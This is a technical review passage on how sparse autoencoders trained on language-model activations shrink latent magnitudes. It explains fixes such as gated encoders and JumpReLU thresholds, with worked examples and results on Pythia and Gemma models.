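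Refined magnitudes become unreliable when two active latents have nearly the same decoder direction. If their inner product is 0.99, raising one magnitude by 0.7 and lowering the other by 0.7 moves the reconstruction by only 0.1. A small stray component in the input can therefore shift a large amount of magnitude from one latent to the other. Chaudhry and colleagues found pairs this similar in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70m.

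Computing time also limits routine use, because refinement solves a new optimization problem for each input. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related procedure that chooses latents one at a time and fits their magnitudes by least squares. It lowered the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to the refitted magnitudes. The procedure took 2.6 times as long as the encoder in the fastest setting, and about 11,000 times as long with an ordinary dense decoder.

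### Repairing a trained SAE

Wright and Sharkey looked for a correction that kept the encoder's speed. They added a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, then retrained selected parts of the SAE on squared error alone. Running Pythia-70m on SAE reconstructions raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and they calculated how much of this increase each repair removed. The figures are averages over the six layers.

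| Retrained parts | Squared error removed | Perplexity increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (more training with the L1 penalty) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors, decoder directions and offset | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The scale factors alone account for about two thirds of the benefit. They don't change any latent's direction or which inputs it fires on, so they shouldn't affect what the latents mean. Retraining the decoder adds the rest by rotating the directions slightly. The retrained directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to the originals, where 1 would mean no rotation. The rotation was largest for weak latents that fired often.

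However, a scale factor can't undo a constant subtraction. If the intensities 5, 1 and 0.3 belong to a single latent on different inputs, the latent's values are 4.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The best scale factor is $1/\gamma$, or about 1.05, which corrects them to 5.03, 0.84 and 0.10. For the corrected values $\gamma$ is exactly 1, but the two weaker ones are still 16 and 65 per cent too low.

Adding 0.2 to each active value would correct all three, but retraining the encoder's offset is a risky way to do this. In a ReLU encoder, the offset determines both how much the encoder subtracts and which readings it sets to zero. If a latent has an offset of −0.2, a reading of 0.3 from its feature becomes 0.1, and a reading of 0.15 from interference becomes zero. Raising the offset to zero restores the 0.3, but the latent then also outputs 0.15 for the interference.

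Without a sparsity penalty, retraining the encoder can turn on latents that the original encoder left off, because doing so reduces the error further. Every version in which Wright and Sharkey retrained the encoder became drastically less sparse, including one that changed only the offset and the scale factors. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by learning a shift that applies only to latents the original encoder activates. This removes the shrinkage bias, but most of the performance gap between the corrected SAEs and their gated SAEs remains.

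Wright and Sharkey's best repair still left about three quarters of the perplexity increase. Missing features and poor directions can cause errors that correcting the magnitudes can't fix. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this on synthetic data by keeping the SAE's decoder but replacing its encoder with an iterative solver. This still performed worse than sparse coding that learned its own directions, which suggests that the decoder was the main bottleneck.

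Better reconstructions do not necessarily make the latents more useful. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which extra solver steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed how well classifiers performed on the latents.

Another repair is to train the SAE on the language model's output instead of the reconstruction error. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) adds a short final training stage that brings the model's predictions on SAE reconstructions closer to its original predictions. The effects on a set of interpretability benchmarks differed between ReLU and TopK SAEs. The paper suggests shrinkage as one possible reason, since it may leave ReLU SAEs more room to improve, but the generally poorer reconstructions of ReLU SAEs could also explain the difference.

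### Penalties that press less on large values

Changing the penalty during training can prevent some of the shrinkage. A square-root penalty, $\lambda\sqrt{a}$, has a slope of $\lambda / (2\sqrt{a})$, which falls as the magnitude grows. For an isolated feature with intensity $g$, the best magnitude satisfies

$$a = g - \frac{\lambda}{4\sqrt{a}}$$

The penalty shrinks strong features less than L1 does, but weak features more. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it reduces intensities of 5 and 1 to 4.96 and 0.89, while L1 reduces them to 4.8 and 0.8. It reduces an intensity of 0.3 to 0, while L1 reduces it to 0.1.

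*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* penalises $a^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training, which is called p-annealing. The penalty starts as L1 and approaches a count of the active latents. P-annealing improved $\gamma$ about as much as gated SAEs did, but kept the ordinary ReLU encoder. In later tests on Pythia-160M, *Aligned Training* (2026) found that p-annealing alone left roughly 27 per cent of latents dead (they never fired). Combining it with a method that keeps encoder and decoder directions aligned reduced that share to almost zero.

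By January 2025, Anthropic had also returned to the tanh penalty it set aside in February 2024, using it together with JumpReLU thresholds. For decoder directions of length 1, the penalty on each latent is $\lambda\tanh(4m)$. This is almost flat once $m$ exceeds 1, so it works like a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent.

With the suggested $\lambda = 20$, representing an isolated feature lowers the total loss only if its intensity $g$ is above about 4.5, so that $g^2$ exceeds 20. Above that threshold, the penalty takes practically nothing off the magnitude. Anthropic's earlier L1 default, on activations scaled the same way, subtracted 2.5 from every isolated feature.

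*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a penalty to TopK SAEs that divides the sum of the encoder's activations by the square root of the sum of their squares. Scaling every activation by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so the penalty creates no pressure to shrink them all together. It can still distort their proportions by pushing strong and weak latents further apart. For activations of 2 and 1, the ratio falls if the 2 increases or the 1 decreases.

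In Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive elastic net, the method with adaptive penalties from the previous section, the weight of the L1 penalty on latent $i$ is

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i}\right)^{1/2}$$

limited to between 0.01 and 10. Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the latent's running average and $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages over the most active 5 per cent of latents. (These are the settings for Llama 3.1 8B.) A latent at the reference level has weight 1, and one whose average is 100 times lower has weight 10. Parts of the paper's discussion state the reverse, that highly active latents receive the heavier penalty, which contradicts the formula.

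The paper proves that the method eliminates L1 shrinkage in an idealised limit where the penalty on real features vanishes. The actual penalty weights don't reach that limit. A weight of 0.01 would require a running average 10,000 times the reference, which no latent can reach because the reference includes the most active latents.

Experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues on Pythia-70m suggest that some shrinkage remains. They measure it with a variant of the norm ratio that sums the absolute values of each vector's entries. At an L0 of about 128, the ratio was 0.954 for TopK and 0.876 for the adaptive elastic net. Part of this difference reflects reconstruction quality, since TopK explained 90 per cent of the variance and the adaptive elastic net 85 per cent. If we treat the explained variances as shares of squared length and the reported ratios as ordinary norm ratios, the formula for $\gamma$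 gives about 1.00 for TopK and 0.95 for the adaptive elastic net. This rough conversion suggests that the adaptive method still underestimates magnitudes by about 5 per cent.

The adaptive elastic net's main advantage is that it keeps more latents in use. At the same L0, 3 per cent of its latents were dead on Pythia-70m, compared with 12 per cent for TopK. On Llama 3.1 8B the shares were 39 and 80 per cent, although the TopK baseline lacked the auxiliary loss that usually keeps its latents active. But the adaptive elastic net explained only 47 per cent of the variance on Llama, compared with 66 per cent for TopK.

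## Gated encoders: separate paths for detection and magnitude

A ReLU encoder can distort magnitudes even without an L1 penalty, because its offset sets both the threshold at which a latent turns on and the zero point from which its magnitude is measured. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the gated SAE to separate the two.

### One offset for two purposes

Let $q$ be the projection of the activation vector onto a latent's encoder direction. A ReLU latent then has the form

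$$m = s \cdot \max(0,\ q - t)$$

where $s$ is a gain and $t$ is the threshold.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two roles of $t$ with a feature present on half of the inputs. When the feature is absent, interference from other features spreads the readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings lie around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ideally, the latent would output the reading when the feature is present and zero when it is absent.

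With $t = 0$ and a gain of 1, the ReLU reproduces nearly every reading of the feature, but it also fires on half of the inputs without it. Moving the threshold to 1 cuts these false activations to 16 per cent and loses only about 2 per cent of the true ones. However, every remaining magnitude is now too low by 1. A gain of 2 corrects the average but doubles every deviation from it:

| Reading | ReLU, threshold 1, gain 1 | ReLU, threshold 1, gain 2 | Jump at 1 |
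|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The reading of 3.0 is twice the reading of 1.5, but the ReLU with gain 2 gives an output four times as large. No other gain fixes this. The best gain for inputs with the feature, about 1.8, lowers the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.20. The last column uses a threshold of 1 but measures magnitude from 0, so it reproduces every reading above the threshold.

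Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer this explanation as an aid to intuition and did not test it empirically. They hold the encoder direction fixed, although training can change it. The low threshold is harmful only because it makes the SAE less sparse, since letting the interference through helps reconstruction.

It is also unclear how many features vary continuously in intensity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that most are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that their coefficients reflect the model's confidence. If a feature's intensity were always 2, the spread in the readings would come entirely from interference, and the ReLU with gain 2 would double that spread.

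### The gated encoder

A gated encoder starts from one reading per latent, $q_i = e_i \cdot (x - b)$, and uses it twice:

$$\pi_i = q_i + \beta_i \qquad\quad z_i = s_i q_i + c_i$$

$$m_i = \begin{cases} \max(0, z_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate path computes $\pi_i$, which determines only whether the latent is active, and the magnitude path computes $z_i$, which supplies its value. Both paths share the encoder row $e_i$, but each has its own offset ($\beta_i$ or $c_i$), and the magnitude path also has a positive scale $s_i$. Because the row is shared, the gated encoder adds only two numbers per latent to a standard SAE. Using separate encoder rows for each path would increase the total number of parameters by about 50 per cent.

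Because the paths share a row, the encoder is equivalent to one linear map followed by a jump. The gate opens when $q_i > -\beta_i$. Multiplying both sides by $s_i$ and adding $c_i$ turns this condition into

$$z_i > \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = c_i - s_i \beta_i$$

The latent therefore outputs $z_i$ when $z_i$ is above both $\theta_i$ and zero, and outputs zero otherwise. For the toy feature, $s = 1$, $c = 0$ and $\beta = -1$ give $\theta = 1$, which matches the jump in the table. If $\theta_i$ is zero or negative, the latent is an ordinary ReLU. JumpReLU SAEs, covered in the next section, learn $\theta_i$ directly.

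The sudden jump makes some methods of tracing a model's computation less reliable. One is integrated gradients, which estimates a latent's influence by adding up gradients along a path of gradually changing inputs.

### Training the gate

The gate is hard to train because its output is either 0 or 1. A slight change in $\pi_i$ almost never changes that output, so the reconstruction error gives the gate offset no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work around this with a loss of three terms:

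$$\|x - \hat{x}(m)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \max(0, \pi_i) \;+\; \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\max(0, \pi))\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the actual reconstruction. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive parts of the gate's pre-activations, which on its own would push every gate shut. The third counteracts this by requiring the same positive parts to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps this auxiliary task from changing the decoder directions.

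The second and third terms together are the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE, so the gate's values shrink as L1 magnitudes do. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.4$, intensities of 5, 1 and 0.3 become 4.8, 0.8 and 0.1, but these values only open the gate. The magnitude path can use $s = 1$ and $c = 0$ to output 5, 1 and 0.3 exactly. Gating therefore removes the shrinkage from features that pass the gate, but the penalty still keeps the gate closed for intensities below $\lambda/2$, such as 0.15, so the encoder outputs zero for them.

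The L1 term can directly change the encoder rows and the gate offsets. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' pseudo-code, it can also directly change the decoder offset $b$, because the encoder subtracts $b$ from the input. It cannot directly change the decoder directions, the scales $s_i$ or the magnitude offsets $c_i$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that the gate penalty gives no gradient to the parameters used only for magnitudes.

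Both paths share the encoder rows, so the penalty can still change the directions the SAE uses to compute magnitudes. The scale $s_i$ can compensate for a row that is too short, but not for one that points in the wrong direction.

Three variants tested these choices on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder made performance worse, which supports keeping the shrunken gate values away from the decoder. Removing the scales $s_i$ made performance slightly worse, as did giving each path its own encoder rows, even though separate rows add flexibility.

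The choice of L1 penalty seems to matter less. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) switched to one that multiplies each value by the length of its decoder direction. The balance between sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same, and training no longer needed a procedure for reviving dead latents.

### Bias and sparsity in trained models

On GELU-1L, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ was close to 1 for gated SAEs. On Pythia-2.8B, it was between 0.985 and 1.012 for all the gated SAEs they list. The L1 SAEs shrank their reconstructions most on attention-layer outputs, where $\gamma$ was between 0.75 and 0.93, apart from one SAE that hardly ever fired.

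The lack of average bias is largely expected from the design, because only the squared error influences $s_i$ and $c_i$, which can rescale a latent's magnitudes without affecting its gate. As with TopK, the magnitude on any particular input can still be wrong.

$\gamma$ can vary more when training goes less well, as it did on Gemma-7B. For gated SAEs on the layer 6 residual stream (the state that passes from layer to layer), $\gamma$ was between 0.996 and 1.006 in the seven runs with $\lambda$ of at least 0.0001, but ranged from 0.98 to 2.56 with weaker penalties. The run at 2.56 still preserved almost all of the model's ability to predict text, so a few extremely long reconstructions may have dominated the average.

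Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity at many sites. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured fidelity as loss recovered, which is 100 per cent if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations, and 0 per cent if it predicts no better than with those activations set to zero. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a gated SAE recovered 97.1 per cent with an L0 of 12.3, while an L1 SAE needed an L0 of 27.8.

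The comparison allowed for the cost of gating. Each training step runs the decoder twice, which takes up to 50 per cent more computation, so the L1 SAEs had 50 per cent more latents. Gated SAEs still had the better balance of sparsity and fidelity at every Pythia-2.8B site. On Gemma-7B they did so at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP-output sites. (MLPs are the blocks that process each token separately.)

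### Why correcting the magnitudes is not enough

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting the magnitudes of L1 SAEs leaves most of the performance gap between them and gated SAEs. They trained L1 SAEs on GELU-1L with the same number of latents as the gated ones and froze them. They then learned a new scale and offset for each latent, which applied only when the frozen encoder turned the latent on. The corrected SAEs had the same architecture as gated SAEs but kept the directions found by L1 training.

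The correction improved the loss-recovered metric only slightly, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of gating comes from better encoder and decoder directions. An L1 SAE learns its directions while the penalty is distorting its magnitudes, and correcting the magnitudes afterwards leaves those directions unchanged.

Better-placed thresholds may also account for some of the gap, because the frozen SAEs kept their original rule for turning latents on. L1 SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents that raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these activations alone might close part of the gap.

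A further experiment compared the decoders alone by replacing each encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative method that chooses latents and fits their magnitudes separately for every input. Gated decoders had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. However, the best L1 decoder (from an SAE with an L0 of about 99) performed about as well as the best gated decoder (L0 of about 20).

Gated encoders also came closer than L1 encoders to matching gradient pursuit. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come more from how the encoder selects latents and estimates their magnitudes than from the decoder directions.

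Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B without knowing which type of SAE each came from, and labelled each uninterpretable (scored 0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test gave $p = 0.060$, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

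The difference was largest for MLP outputs, at 0.40 points, and close to zero elsewhere. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add in the NeurIPS 2024 version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the raters were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting SAEs. The raters looked mainly at the inputs that activated each latent most strongly, so the study provides little evidence about whether weak magnitudes are meaningful.

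### Magnitudes with a sign

A standard gated SAE outputs only non-negative magnitudes. A property that can vary in opposite directions, such as pressure being too high or too low, therefore needs two latents with opposite decoder directions. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let one latent represent both directions.

Their encoder reads $q_i$ along the latent's own decoder direction and calculates a gate value $\pi_i = \alpha_i q_i + \beta_i$. The gate has an upper and a lower threshold:

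$$m_i = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ s_i^+ q_i + c_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > \delta_i^+ \\ -\max(0,\ -s_i^- q_i + c_i) & \text{if } \pi_i < -\delta_i^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When both thresholds are 1, the scales are 1 and the offsets are 0, readings of −3, −0.5 and 2 become −3, 0 and 2. A signed version of the Lasso's soft threshold would move each active value 1 closer to zero, giving −2, 0 and 1.

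Wieciech and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 128 directions in 512 dimensions. Each direction was active on 5 per cent of inputs, and when active, its intensity was positive 70 per cent of the time and negative otherwise. For each sign, they calculated how much the SAE's estimates had to be scaled to best match the planted intensities. A factor above 1 means the estimates are too small, which is the opposite of how $\gamma$ is read.

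| SAE | Latents | Factor for positive intensities | Factor for negative intensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 128 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Gated | 256 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed soft threshold | 128 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Sign-aware gated | 128 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The sign-aware SAE's estimates were about 4 to 5 per cent too small, compared with about 20 per cent for the signed soft threshold, so allowing negative values is not enough to prevent shrinkage. With 128 latents, the ordinary gated SAE had too few to give every direction a pair, and its estimates of negative intensities were almost unrelated to the true ones. With 256 latents, it was as accurate as the sign-aware SAE, so the advantage of a signed latent is that it replaces two ordinary ones.

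The results on language models are harder to interpret. Wieciech and colleagues fitted the same kind of factors on held-out activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, where the true intensities are unknown. The median factors for positive and negative values differed by at most 0.05, so the encoder treats the two signs alike, but this doesn't show that either is on the right scale. The medians ranged from about 1.9 to 3.2 instead of being close to 1. They attribute these higher medians to how the gate selects inputs, not to L1 shrinkage.

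When a trained latent turned on, the median jump was between 0.19 and 0.66 times its typical active magnitude, depending on the site. At most 4 per cent of latents started from zero, as a ReLU would. A typical latent therefore can't represent very weak intensities, even if its stronger magnitudes are accurate.

These experiments also confirmed that the auxiliary term is important. Without it, SAEs on Pythia-1B's MLP outputs had an L0 of about 2 whatever the value of $\lambda$, and 98 per cent of their latents were dead. Learning the thresholds caused a separate problem on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, where reconstruction often collapsed soon after the thresholds began to train. Runs that reset the thresholds of dead latents avoided the collapse.

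Opposite signs rarely corresponded to opposite meanings. Two language models judged text samples from the positive and negative sides of 150 latents, with the SAE and side hidden. They agreed on 135 latents and labelled only two of these as clear opposites. They labelled 64 per cent of the latents as combining unrelated features, about the same as for random pairings (65 per cent).

Positive and negative values of a latent nevertheless had opposite effects on the language model's output. When Wieciech and colleagues pushed a latent to a strongly positive value and then to a strongly negative one, the changes in next-token probabilities had an average correlation of −0.83. Pushing the activations both ways along random directions gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.49. The sign of a latent therefore indicates which way it pushes the output, but a negative value usually measures a different feature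 rather than a negative amount of the same one.

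## JumpReLU: learning a threshold for each latent

A gated SAE learns the position of each latent's jump only indirectly, through an L1 penalty and an auxiliary reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs drop both and learn the position itself. *Jumping Ahead* introduced them with this activation function:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own positive threshold $\theta_i$. With a threshold of 0.6, a pre-activation of 0.59 becomes zero and one of 0.61 stays at 0.61. The loss is

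$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|m\|_0$$

where $\|m\|_0$ is the number of active latents on the input. An active latent costs $\lambda$ whether its magnitude is 0.7 or 7, so lowering a magnitude saves nothing unless the latent turns off altogether. This removes the incentive that causes L1 shrinkage.

The L0 penalty also gives no gradient to the encoder rows, the offsets or the decoder, so these parameters train on squared error alone. In a gated SAE, by contrast, the L1 penalty can change the encoder rows. Interference can still lower JumpReLU magnitudes through regression dilution.

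### A gradient for the threshold

The threshold, like the offset of a gate, gets no ordinary gradient. If a latent's pre-activation is 0.9, raising its threshold from 0.6 doesn't change the loss until the threshold reaches 0.9, where the loss jumps.

The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly. A slightly higher threshold turns the latent off on those inputs whose pre-activations were just above the old one. Each of these inputs saves $\lambda$ but loses whatever the latent contributed to the reconstruction. The gradient of the average loss is

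$$\frac{\partial E[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(E[B_i \mid p_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\Big)\, \rho_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how common such readings are. $B_i$ is the reconstruction benefit, the amount by which the squared error falls when the latent turns on with magnitude $\theta_i$. For a decoder direction of length 1,

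$$B_i = 2\theta_i\, w_i \cdot r_i - \theta_i^2$$

where $r_i$ is the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained.

Hardly any input lands exactly on the threshold, so training has to estimate this gradient from inputs nearby. *Jumping Ahead* does so with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the jump when computing the output but substitutes an invented slope when computing gradients. For pre-activations within a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold, the substitutes are

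$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \theta_i} \to -\frac{\theta_i}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \|m\|_0}{\partial \theta_i} \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

and outside the window both are zero. If the readings in the window are evenly spread, raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ turns the latent off on a fraction $\delta/\varepsilon$ of them, and each loses a magnitude of about $\theta_i$. Averaged over a batch, the invented slopes estimate the true gradient in much the same way as a histogram estimates a density.

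For example, let $\lambda = 0.4$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If 20 of 1,000 inputs have pre-activations between 0.4 and 0.6, and the average benefit there is 0.25, the estimated gradient is

$$\frac{20}{1000 \times 0.2}\,(0.25 - 0.4) = -0.015$$

The negative sign means that gradient descent raises the threshold.

### Where the threshold comes to rest

The threshold stops moving when

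$$E[B_i \mid p_i = \theta_i] = \lambda$$

that is, where the average reconstruction benefit of keeping the latent at that value equals the cost of an active latent. If the benefit at the current threshold is smaller than $\lambda$, the threshold rises, and if it is larger, the threshold falls.

The condition is easy to solve when the decoder directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and match their encoder rows. A reading of $\theta$ then means that the unexplained part of the input has exactly $\theta$ along the latent's direction. The benefit is $2\theta^2 - \theta^2 = \theta^2$, so

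$$\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

Zhu and colleagues get the same result from sparse coding. Their formula is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ because they halve the squared error.

With $\lambda = 0.4$, this hard threshold sets values below 0.63 to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The soft threshold of an L1 penalty with the same $\lambda$ sets values below 0.2 to zero and subtracts 0.2 from the rest.

| True intensity | L1 penalty (soft threshold) | L0 penalty (hard threshold) |
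|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The hard threshold removes more weak features here because the same $\lambda$ gives it a higher cut-off than the L1 penalty. An L0 penalty with $\lambda = 0.04$ would also cut off at 0.2, and it would return 0.3 and 0.5 unchanged. To cut off at 0.63, an L1 penalty would need $\lambda \approx 1.26$ and would subtract 0.63 from every stronger feature. For isolated features, hard thresholding therefore gives more accurate magnitudes at any given cut-off, although it still removes features just below the cut-off.

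The density $\rho_i$ affects how fast the threshold moves but not where it stops, so under this loss a rare feature and a common one can have the same threshold. If a latent's readings form two groups separated by a gap, the density in the gap is zero and the threshold can sit anywhere inside it, so its exact value means very little.

Nothing in the resting condition depends on whether the feature is truly present. Take the earlier directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the SAE has a latent for feature 1 but none for feature 2. An input with only feature 2, at intensity 1.5, is the vector $(0.9, 1.2)$. Latent 1 reads 0.9, and turning it on lowers the squared error from 2.25 to 1.44. This benefit of 0.81 is well above $\lambda = 0.4$, so the latent fires although its feature is absent. On an input with only feature 1 at intensity 0.5, the benefit is 0.25 and the latent stays off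 although its feature is present. (If the SAE had an active latent for feature 2, that latent would explain part of the reading and the benefit would change.)

A learned threshold is the activation level above which a latent reduces squared error by enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty. Further evidence is needed to conclude that the feature is present only above that level.

### Window width and scarce samples

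If the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is too narrow, the estimates are noisy because the window contains few inputs, but if it is too wide, the window includes inputs that are not representative of those at the threshold.

For the isolated latent, a wide window can move the resting point. Inputs just below the threshold each add about $2\theta^2$ to the estimated benefit because the latent is off, while inputs just above it add nothing because the latent is on and already reconstructs its feature. The average is the correct $\theta^2$ only if equally many inputs lie on each side. Weak readings are usually more common than strong ones, so a wide window may catch more inputs below the threshold. If three quarters lie below, the estimated benefit is about $1.5\,\theta^2$, and with $\lambda = 0.4$ the threshold settles near 0.52 instead of 0.63.

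*Jumping Ahead* scales the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$, which worked well across several models and layers. Replacing the rectangular window with a smooth one made little difference.

This window is very narrow. If 100 perpendicular features contributed equally to a squared length of 1, each would have an intensity of 0.1. Suppose a latent fires on 1 per cent of tokens, with values spread evenly over a range of 0.2. The window contains one in 200 of those activations, or about one sample every five batches of 4,096 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 would get only about 400 samples in a training run of 8 billion tokens.

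In replies under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post that announced the method, its developers confirm that hardly any activations fall inside the window, even for the most frequent latents. They think the noise averages out because each step moves the threshold only slightly, and larger batches did not help much. They also suspect that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. Badly placed thresholds on rare latents would barely affect fidelity scores, because these latents contribute little to the average error.

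### The initial threshold

*Jumping Ahead* starts every threshold at 0.001, about 1 per cent of the typical intensity in the example above. Almost any positive reading passes its threshold at first, and the thresholds have to rise a long way before the SAE becomes sparse.

By a rough calculation, raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.05 takes at least 55,000 steps, or some 230 million tokens, and longer if the window is often empty. The trained parameter is the logarithm of the threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, and it must rise by 3.9. The optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step on average, and the learning rate is 0.00007.

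This fits a practitioner's report in the 2025 blog post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* that, with the original recipe, L0 barely drops and seems not to respond to $\lambda$ until about a billion tokens into training. The practitioner never got the recipe to work on a toy model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0 for their synthetic data and then saw few dead latents.

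A higher starting value doesn't guarantee stable training. The sign-aware gated SAEs of Wieciech and colleagues stayed stable from starting values of both 0.001 and 0.5 with the threshold resets mentioned earlier. Every run without resets became at least partly unstable.

### Aiming for a chosen L0

With the plain L0 penalty, researchers have to find by trial and error which $\lambda$ produces the sparsity they want. *Jumping Ahead* also gives a penalty that aims for a chosen number of active latents, $L^*$:

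$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|m\|_0}{L^*} - 1\right)^2$$

In tests on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs came close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained with the plain penalty.

This changes the cost of an active latent from a constant to approximately

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L^*}\left(\frac{\|m\|_0}{L^*} - 1\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a target of 100 active latents, the marginal penalty for activating another latent is 0.002 when 110 are active, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.045 for an isolated feature. When 130 are active, the marginal penalty is 0.006 and the threshold is 0.077. The marginal penalty is zero at the target, and below the target, activating another latent lowers the penalty. The thresholds therefore adjust until roughly the requested number of latents are active, however many features the inputs contain. Halving the target removes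 weaker features even without new evidence that they are noise.

Noisy pre-activations can also make a JumpReLU SAE miss its target number of active latents. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 and added random noise to the pre-activations before the threshold, which shifted the number of active latents away from the target.

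### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

In its main test, *Jumping Ahead* compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. The comparison covered the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31, with each design trained at several levels of sparsity. The main measure of fidelity was how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the reconstructions replaced its original activations.

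At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than gated SAEs. They matched TopK SAEs and were often slightly better. They also took less compute to train, because they need neither a gated SAE's second decoder pass nor TopK's partial sorting. The results come from a single model, though the researchers mention similar preliminary findings on Pythia.

Better fidelity may come from better magnitudes, supports or directions, and this comparison doesn't separate them. One informal experiment suggests that the penalty matters as well as the jump. In the replies to the announcement, the developers say that keeping JumpReLU but replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave a worse balance of sparsity and fidelity.

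To compare interpretability, five people rated whether each of 405 latents from 81 SAEs mostly had a single meaning, maybe had one, or did not. The three designs scored about the same. The raters saw examples from the full range of each latent's values, so the result is better evidence about weak activations than the earlier study of gated SAEs, whose raters looked mainly at the strongest activations.

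An automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's value on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, though correlations varied widely within each group. Correlation doesn't change when every value is too low by the same factor or amount, so this test can't detect shrinkage.

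### Latents that fire very often

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated SAEs did. These made up less than 0.06 per cent of each SAE's latents, or fewer than 80, but they tended to be harder to interpret.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency across latents. A few very frequent latents cost no more than many rare ones with the same total. They therefore added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $f_i$, which gives a penalty of the form

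$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse.

The extra term also changes the thresholds. The penalty in the resting condition becomes $\lambda(1 + 2f_i/f_0)$, so common latents must reduce the squared reconstruction error by more to stay on. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $f_0 = 0.1$, an isolated latent that fires on 10 per cent of inputs gets a threshold of 1.10, while one that fires on 0.1 per cent gets 0.64. The SAE therefore discards a common property at some intensities where it would keep a rare one.

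Smith and colleagues are unsure whether removing these latents is an improvement. Some may represent meaningful directions that nobody has managed to interpret, and the penalty may only split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

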